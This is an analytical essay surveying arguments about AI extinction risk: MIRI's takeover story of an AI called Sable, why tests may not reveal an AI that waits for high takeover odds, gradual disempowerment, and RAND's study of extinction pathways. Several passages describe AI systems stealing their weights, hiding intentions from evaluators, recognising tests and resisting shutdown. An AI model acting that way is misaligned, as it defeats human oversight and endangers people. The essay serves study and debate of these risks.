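But thinking is only part of inventing. Suppose a weapon would take human scientists ten years to develop, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. At ten thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about eight hours, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about ten times faster. MIRI accepts that experiments are a bottleneck but says there are ways to reduce it. Designers of space probes, for example, can't run many real tests, so they plan carefully and use simulations. A superintelligence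 could do the same, and might prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments on small things are quick.

The book illustrates the threat with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs it where nobody is watching, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. Huntington (2026), reviewing the book in *Family Medicine*, notes its use of storytelling, analogies and fables.

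Kraus argues that people could have stopped the takeover at several points in the story. Better security might have kept the weights from leaving the company, and stricter laboratory controls might have prevented the pandemic. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a system writes and flag signs of a plot. The story also requires people to be remarkably inattentive, since Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI during a plague that lasts for years.

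MIRI would answer that blocking one plan achieves little, since a superintelligence could prepare many and needs only one to work. How much this helps the AI depends on what happens when a plan fails. If it has ten independent plans with a 20% chance each and tries them all at once, at least one works 89% of the time. If it has to try them one by one, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people in time to stop it for good, its chance of success drops to 33%. The argument therefore depends about as much on the AI's secrecy as on its ingenuity. Researchers at RAND have studied the separate question of whether any plan could physically kill everyone.

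A superintelligence might also have to fight other AI systems. Kraus notes that there could be billions of capable agents by the time a superintelligence emerges, and any of them might resist being ruled by it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody knows how to align these agents, the agents have no reason to side with humans and could make a deal among themselves. This reply depends on alignment failing in nearly all of the agents, because if even a fraction of them sided with humanity, people would have powerful allies.

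### Would it spare people?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to hate anyone. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass at a construction site. The air, water, food and sunlight that people need are also useful for almost any other project. People might also build a rival superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to get rid of them early. And if self-copying machines spread quickly enough, MIRI thinks their waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable within months, whether or not the AI considers people at all.

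One hope is that an AI would trade with people. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at producing everything gains by trading with a weaker one. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. Ants therefore have something to offer, but people can't negotiate with them as they could with an AI.

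Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and leaves out theft. Suppose an AI could gain 10 units of value a year by trading with the people of some region, or 1,000 by covering their land with solar panels and computers. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring them, as the law predicts, but seizing the land is better still unless the seizure uses up more than 990 units a year. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which were sent to glue factories when cars arrived, despite Ricardo's law. People and AI systems might trade profitably for a while, but trade protects the weaker side only as long as its labour is worth more than the resources it uses, or those resources are hard to take by force.

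A better hope, put forward by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that AI might care about people a little. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that it attacked the argument from trade but ignored this one. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, so even a slight concern for the people on it might be enough for it to spare them.

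This argument has two difficulties. Sparing people would take a small share of an AI's resources only if it already had the rest of the solar system. At the beginning, all its factories would be on Earth, and working around people would slow it down. The AI would also have to care about people as they are. An AI with a faint interest in something like happy humans might find better uses for the same matter, such as making simpler creatures that fit its idea of happiness more exactly.

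I don't think these difficulties justify near certainty. Training data is full of human concerns, and a trace of them could easily survive in a system that is otherwise badly misaligned. But if people survived only as wards on one planet, the result would still be an existential catastrophe under most definitions. If humanity's future would have been worth 80 and life on that planet is worth 4, 95% of the value is lost. Christiano's argument is therefore a good objection to "everyone dies", but a much weaker one to the claim that humanity would lose its future.

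### Why there might be only one try

Extinction is obviously irreversible. In this argument, though, irreversibility is also part of the explanation of why the catastrophe happens.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the development of AI into two periods: Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Engineers have to align AI Before and rely on the result After. They can test as much as they like Before, but they can't test whether the alignment holds in an AI capable of killing everyone without risking everyone's life.

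Engineers usually get complicated things to work by trying again after failures. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Engineers' past successes are therefore a poor guide to their chances on a problem that allows only one attempt.

The supplement illustrates the gap with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose people are thinking of making Bob dictator of their country, and first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up. As the country's dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. He had no option like that in the town, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he'd do with a real army.

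By the rule from the last section, an AI gains by attempting a takeover only when its chance of success, p, is greater than the share of its goals it can achieve by cooperating, s. If s is 90%, the AI behaves well in every test where p is 10%, 50% or 80%, then attempts a takeover when p reaches 95%, even though its goals haven't changed. Until then, its record would be the same as that of an AI that would never betray anyone.

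Testers could try to fool an AI into thinking it could take over, but the supplement argues that an AI gullible enough to believe this is a different AI from one that can recognize a real opportunity. Testing an AI in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can do no real harm, has the same weakness. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* compares an AI that behaves well there to a child who behaves well under supervision at home and then leaves for college. Models are already learning to recognize when they are being evaluated, a former evaluator told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

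All this shows that there will be a first time if AI ever becomes powerful enough, but not that the first time will go badly. If each attempt had a 99% chance of success, having only one would be tolerable. One commenter on Barak's post agreed that the two periods differ but thought they might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a less comforting example. Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions for a wide range of things, with only small hints of trouble, such as a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who relied on it to send a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed. It was, however, good enough to get people to the Moon. Nobody knows whether going from a weak AI to a superintelligence is more like going to the Moon or to another star, and having only one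 try is much more frightening if it is like going to another star.

### Practice, warnings and gradual progress

Barak's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares see two distinct periods where he expects a continuum. AI abilities have grown quickly but smoothly, and different skills become superhuman at different times. He expects many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last and with a slightly more responsible job. An early Bob might be an intern, a later one a manager, and still later ones might run a town and then a province. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly until people put one in charge of the world, even though no Bob does anything else perfectly.

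He accepts that if AI systems came to run much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, possibly up to extinction. But he expects failures of growing size before then, so if humanity still ended badly, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky replied that even if the change from failures people can learn from to failures that kill the observer is gradual, people still need to generalize from one to the other. This is right, but the size of the step matters. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, a safety method has to generalize only slightly further each time. The reply is strongest if the AI's *options* change abruptly while its abilities improve smoothly. That could happen, since an attempted takeover tends to succeed or fail as a whole.

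The rule about p and s supports Barak's claim about warnings. An AI that expects its developers to delete it has little to lose, so it would gain from attempting a takeover even if its chance of success were small. The attempt would probably fail, and people would notice. If companies train many misaligned systems with different goals, it would be odd if all of them were content enough to wait.

Another commenter on the post described how the warnings could still stop before a takeover became possible. Suppose AI systems above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, while a takeover requires a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then catch and study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work on systems up to Y. The schemers they catch might also be unrepresentative because they were the ones that got caught. The rest could wait more easily if each were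 as happy for a successor to take over as to do so itself.

It also matters how long people have to work with near-human AGI before it becomes obviously superintelligent. A reader of *The Problem* asked whether having three years would change its conclusion, and thought this would make the chance of a takeover much harder to analyse. During those years AI might do much of the alignment research itself, which Kraus considers perhaps the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus says it's hard to rule out a period in which AI is capable enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use. How long that period might last depends on the speed of AI progress, which is itself a large dispute.

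I think the objection about gradual progress is the most damaging of those considered here. Even if there will be a first critical test, gradual progress would give people many chances beforehand to discover that their methods are failing, and the argument holds only if they miss or ignore nearly all of them. They might, especially if companies are racing, but that is a prediction about institutions as much as about AI.

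### Can anyone test the argument?

No experiment can safely test whether superintelligence would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for making a case that is untestable in this way. Barak likewise suspects that no result from today's systems would change their minds, because they could always say it comes from the period Before.

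When he asked what evidence would count, one commenter suggested models almost never failing safety tests, for example by lying in their reasoning or deleting a codebase. Another suggestion was a complete understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. The commenter said this would substantially change their expectations but probably not their overall view. So evidence can change the views of at least some people who share these worries, though perhaps not by much.

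Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to test a related hypothesis, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is weaker than MIRI's claim because it is about unlimited optimisation, not about any system that people will build.

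They take a typical argument for the hypothesis and list what a model must contain for the argument to arise. They compare this to a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which can't be settled with a model in which the Moon stands still.

| What the model needs | Why the argument requires it | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts built from simpler parts | People can't specify their values perfectly | A game with buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
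| Surroundings that the AI can take apart | Almost anything is a possible resource | A virtual conference hall with inert furniture |
| An outcome that represents extinction | People depend on their surroundings to live | A racing game in which boats can only crash |
| Some way around restrictions, such as using other agents, making copies or disabling safeguards | A powerful AI can evade limits on its actions | A game in which the rules are beyond the AI's reach and nothing unexpected can happen |

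For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy in the model and show that it is the best. They can do this for small decision problems, but those leave out most of the table. For example, in the last section's theorem about an AI that can be switched off, the outcomes are just labels, with no people in them and nothing to dismantle. The real world includes everything in the table, but nobody can work out the best strategy there.

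Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the dynamics behind extinction risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. If so, we would expect to lack a convincing model either way, and its absence is not good evidence that the danger is imaginary. It would also mean that MIRI can't derive its 90% figure from theory and has to rely on judgement about analogies such as evolution and space probes. An unsolvable model can still be useful for experiments, and researchers can test parts of the argument with ordinary methods, for instance by checking whether a given alignment method gets better or worse as models grow.

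Some mathematicians hope to improve the theory. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined its advisory panel. Gowers explained in October 2026 that he had joined because he didn't know how worried he should be. He had long been more anxious about climate change.

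Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. His own earlier objections now seemed to him to be "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people when they first think about a subject and have well-known answers. Those answers may themselves be open to rebuttal, and he remained far too uncertain to urge any particular view of the risk on his readers. He still thought mathematicians should work on reducing it, because lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

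## Gradual disempowerment: catastrophe without a decisive event

Yudkowsky and Soares predict a takeover that would be over before people could respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe with no takeover. In this scenario, AI improves steadily, companies and governments give it more of their work, and people lose influence over the economy, the state and their culture until they can no longer get it back. This could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each does roughly what its owner asks.

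### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to institutions as well as to AI. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also can't run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible cause may matter more.

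Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers get that money from their jobs. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, people would lose the wages that now let them influence what gets produced.

Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas also depend on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, chose and spread most of what people read, because a harmful idea could then outlast the communities it harmed.

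Past machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. AI could be different because it might do the new jobs better than people too. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so rising wages would be weak evidence against the argument.

### A state that stops depending on its taxpayers

Suppose a democracy gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. AI gradually replaces its workers, and after 30 years wage taxes bring in only 10%, while taxes on AI profits bring in most of the rest. A long general strike, which would once have bankrupted the government, would now barely affect its budget.

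In the imaginary state, the government also has less reason to invest in its citizens, and schools are mostly an expense. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even autocracies needed educated citizens, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

Meanwhile, the government automates its police and army, because AI is cheaper and rival states are doing the same. Nobody is planning a coup, but the government no longer relies on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems also draft laws and advise politicians on them, and eventually most people can't understand the law without AI.

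Finally, the government pays an income to citizens who can't find work. This keeps them fed, but it also gives the government power over them, whereas before they had some power over the government because it needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people depend more on the state just as the state has less reason to listen to them. Elections continue, but a government that ignores voters loses much less than it once did.

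States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison for governments that no longer depend on their workers' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably, but they can't vote out their government. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But Norway also depends on its workers' taxes, and nobody has yet seen what happens to a democracy that doesn't. *Position* recommends that legislators pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about citizens.

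Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same channels that would let a healthy economy or culture correct the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, which would then increase those profits. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places culture at the start of this spiral, because it supplies the values people use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions, though researchers disagree about how large those effects are.

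Gradual disempowerment could begin before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams mostly relay the AI's judgement, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though humans officially still do it.

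### Rich but powerless, or unable to survive

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people's income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy, increasingly run by and for AI systems, grows by 8%. After 50 years, people's income would be 2.7 times as high, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100% to about 6%.

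In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food unaffordable even in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch based this figure on personal judgement rather than a model. He expects machines to become able to sustain an economy without people, who then die from pollution, resource depletion or war.

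It is less clear whether relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a distinction by Bales between domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main role in deciding humanity's future. The rich people in the example are mainly disenfranchised. Kulveit and colleagues still consider this an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Under an expected-value definition, the answer depends on how good people's lives are and whether the AI systems do anything valuable with the other 94%.

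### Does a catastrophe need a date?

Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean a "single decisive event", the moment when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of a sudden disaster the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society that these earlier problems hadn't weakened might have survived the same attack.

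Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so her reply gives little support for calling the collapse "unrecoverable".

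Her scenario also ends with a dramatic event. A historian could date the catastrophe to the blackout, even though its causes went back decades. The gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe may have no single day to which a historian could date it.

Suppose each year of delegation destroys 5% of the remaining expected value of humanity's future. More than half is gone after 14 years and more than 90% after 45. No single year is an existential catastrophe at either threshold Greaves suggests, 50% or 90%, but the whole process is, provided that an "event" can last for decades. The catastrophe's date is then year 14 or year 45, depending on the threshold. Historians accept similar vagueness about when the Industrial Revolution began.

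What people can foresee also matters. If it was clear from the beginning that the slide would continue to the end, the future's expected value was already low in year one. The catastrophe was then whatever made the slide so likely, perhaps a failed treaty ten years earlier. Bostrom (2002) calls slow losses of this kind "whimpers" and warns that near-term choices may decide whether humanity starts down a track that inevitably leads to one. Ord could therefore say that there was a decisive moment that nobody noticed. But if the chance of recovery instead shrinks a little every year, with no large drop, Ord's definition would exclude a loss as large as any it includes.

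People who wait for a decisive event before acting might therefore act too late. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, alongside central controls on the most advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital.

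### What would make the loss irreversible

As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, a loss of influence is permanent only if people never regain a realistic means of restoring it. A population that was powerless for a century could still recover.

Lost skills are one obstacle to recovery. In a 2026 paper summarised in the forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo describes how people delegate to AGI because it is more efficient than they are, lose their own abilities, and find it steadily harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline can begin early, since students have little reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take. But people can relearn skills from books, recordings or AI tutors, so the loss might last a generation rather than forever.

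People would find it harder to regain bargaining power. Workers can threaten to strike only while somebody needs their work, and an automated police force could detect and stop a protest before it grew. Retraining wouldn't help if machines also did the new jobs better and more cheaply.

Dependence could make even a working off switch useless. Suppose a parliament keeps the legal right to shut down the AI that runs the country's power grid, hospitals and food deliveries. In the first year, a shutdown would be a nuisance. Thirty years later, when nobody knows how to run these services by hand, a shutdown might kill thousands of people, so threatening one would not be credible. The country would also fall behind any rival that left its systems on.

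Votes, property rights and off switches work best early on, when people still have the skills and leverage to use them. But people may also see the least reason to use them then, because the economy is growing and services are improving.

Still, gradual disempowerment is less certain to be permanent than a hostile takeover, because it doesn't require any AI to want people to stay powerless. Companies and officials who profit from automation would resist a reversal, but people have defeated entrenched interests before. Even a small yearly chance of reversal adds up over a long future, as it did for the dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why recovery might be difficult, but they give less reason to think it would stay almost impossible for millions of years, unless people became extinct or AI systems began to defend their position.

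### Would aligned AI, owners or voters prevent it?

If AI systems are aligned with their users, they could warn people that they are losing control and help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. But they argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, since every system could follow its instructions while competition pushed society in a direction nobody chose.

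A simple game shows how this could happen. Two rival countries each gain 3 units of value by automating their own government, but each country also loses 2 units for every government that is automated, because humans lose some control. Both countries get 0 if neither automates and −1 if both do. But each country is 1 unit better off if it automates, whatever the other does. An honest AI adviser could explain this to both governments without changing either one's best choice.

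A treaty that both sides could enforce would change it, and advanced AI might be very good at negotiating and verifying one. The objection therefore has force, because people with excellent advice would be better placed to cooperate than any previous generation. But they might still fail to cooperate. Scientists have given good warnings about climate change for decades, and governments have still acted slowly.

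If people own the AI companies, they could keep receiving the profits and choosing what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because an investor with shares in the whole economy would also own part of the new industries. But most people own few shares, and all owners depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, which a state might not protect if it no longer needed people.

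Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that people can have political influence without being economically useful. It is weaker evidence about a country where nobody is economically useful, because today's pensioners also have support from workers, who are their children and expect to grow old themselves.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes today's institutions are aligned enough to correct their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it. A related problem for them is that being needed is not enough to secure good treatment. Slave societies depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people and treated them appallingly. People also have to be able to withhold their work, and laws and votes helped them do that. Those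 protections might survive for some time after the work has lost its value.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

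Some resistance is already visible. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, though a town can reject a data centre and still use AI that runs elsewhere. In October, CBS News brought the idea of gradual disempowerment to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain than their account suggests, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

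### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should willingly give up some of their power. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

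Supporters of delegating to AI argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving will cause avoidable deaths. They extend this reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, where refusing to delegate could cause many more deaths.

Other executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026).

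Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

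Amodei's distinction is sensible for any one decision, but the argument from gradual disempowerment is about the combined effect of many decisions. In the imaginary state, nobody voted to let AI govern. Officials automated the army, the police and the drafting of laws, each of which looked like a task. Amodei does accept some limits. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that it may make sense to slow or stop AI deployments that disrupt jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own. Delegation has already gone far in AI development. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September.

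Delegating decisions to AI can be wise when people can judge the results and take the decisions back. Passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and regulators can count the crashes. It is much harder to tell whether an AI is allocating a country's resources well, particularly if people also rely on AI for the evaluation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more.

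Efficiency can also be dangerous. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that slow institutions have given humanity a margin for error, and that AGI would remove it by speeding everything up. Amodei has said that in many cases people will need to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. If the charge is fair, it supports Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that competition will push companies towards the same products whatever their leaders believe.

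Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the sense of inevitability is part of the problem. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gives his own views rather than the company's. Ball rejects the "silent consensus", the widespread belief in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports one of his reasons: people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That counts against the idea that disempowerment closely follows capability, but it can't rule out the model in which wages hold up well and then collapse. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and says to watch for autonomous AI companies beginning to beat human competitors.

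## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied whether AI could kill every human being if it tried, but not whether it would try. The three are researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Extinction is very different from another possible outcome, in which a society could lose control of its future while everyone in it stayed alive and comfortable.

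Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the RAND researchers set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis was based on how adaptable, numerous and widely scattered people are. To refute it, a scenario had to end with everyone dead, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough.

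One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, because the danger might come from something the team hadn't examined. The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate).

### The problem of the last survivors

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and the explosions would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

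The team also considered how AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its decisions, an AI could deceive the decision-makers, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

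The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, although the survivors would be thinly spread, with about a hundred in a city of a million. The team thought an attack could in principle be even deadlier. But people who saw such a pandemic coming would isolate themselves, and the AI would still have to reach them. The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and couldn't rule it out.

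The geoengineering scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Producing that much would take a huge industrial effort, which the AI would have to hide from international monitors. The report calls the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

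The three verdicts differ mainly because each threat would affect the last survivors differently. A nuclear war would leave some people alive, and in a pandemic an attacker would have to find the people who hid. If the whole planet became uninhabitable, people in hiding would die without an attacker having to find them.

The RAND team accepts that a capable attacker might combine several threats, so that no single one had to kill everyone. A collapse would also leave the survivors more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, found none resilient to all seven. Australia does well against the widest range, but it still depends on trade and international cooperation. A refuge from one disaster might therefore fail if several were combined.

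### Four things the AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to stay hidden for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people

Vermeer thinks it is plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Today's systems do not yet have all four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of it.

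An AI might aim to kill everyone only as a means to its final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it might do so to stop people from interfering.

The ability to operate without people may be the most demanding requirement. According to the RAND team, if a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down. But the AI would still have to go after the survivors at that point. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk, records a stronger version of this point from one sceptic. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can maintain itself, so a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI and leave some humans alive.

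This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would succeed if it attacked early. But a superintelligence could presumably work this out too, and wait until it no longer depended on people. In a story by Critch and Tsimerman, AI systems that already rule the world build a fleet of robots and an economy that doesn't need people. The remaining humans don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate. The AI systems attack them only after the robots and the economy are in place.

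### Three layers of defence

Most disasters come nowhere near causing extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain this with three layers of defence. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Resilience comes partly from people who live in remote places or have years of stored food. The probability of extinction within a given period is

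p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails if prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails if both of the others have.

Suppose, for illustration, that by 2100 there is a 10% chance that an AI gets past prevention, a 20% chance that it then gets past response, and a 5% chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of a global catastrophe is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The chance of extinction is 5% of that, or 0.1%.

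Halving any of the three factors halves the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending substantially on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements to each one run out. They make an exception for a layer that is almost certain to fail whatever people do. For example, nobody could do much to keep a large asteroid strike from becoming a global catastrophe, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids and store food.

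This helps explain why people who worry about AI recommend such different things. Yudkowsky and Soares think that response and resilience would be nearly hopeless against a superintelligence, which leaves only prevention. Vermeer recommends AI safety research, but also measures that would help against human attackers too: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

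The 5% for resilience is probably the hardest figure to estimate. *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the possible causes of extinction and concludes that humans "may be hard to wipe out". It finds that the risk from natural threats is extremely low and the risk from human-made ones much more uncertain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from someone who deliberately tries to reach everyone, and they include in this category an AI that kills people to prevent interference. Unlike a natural disaster, such an attacker could anticipate where people would hide and prepare for it.

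As with Carlsmith's premises, the estimate of e also has to assume that prevention and response have already failed, because an AI that got past both is probably unusually capable. If e is 50% instead of 5%, the chance of extinction in the example rises from 0.1% to 1%.

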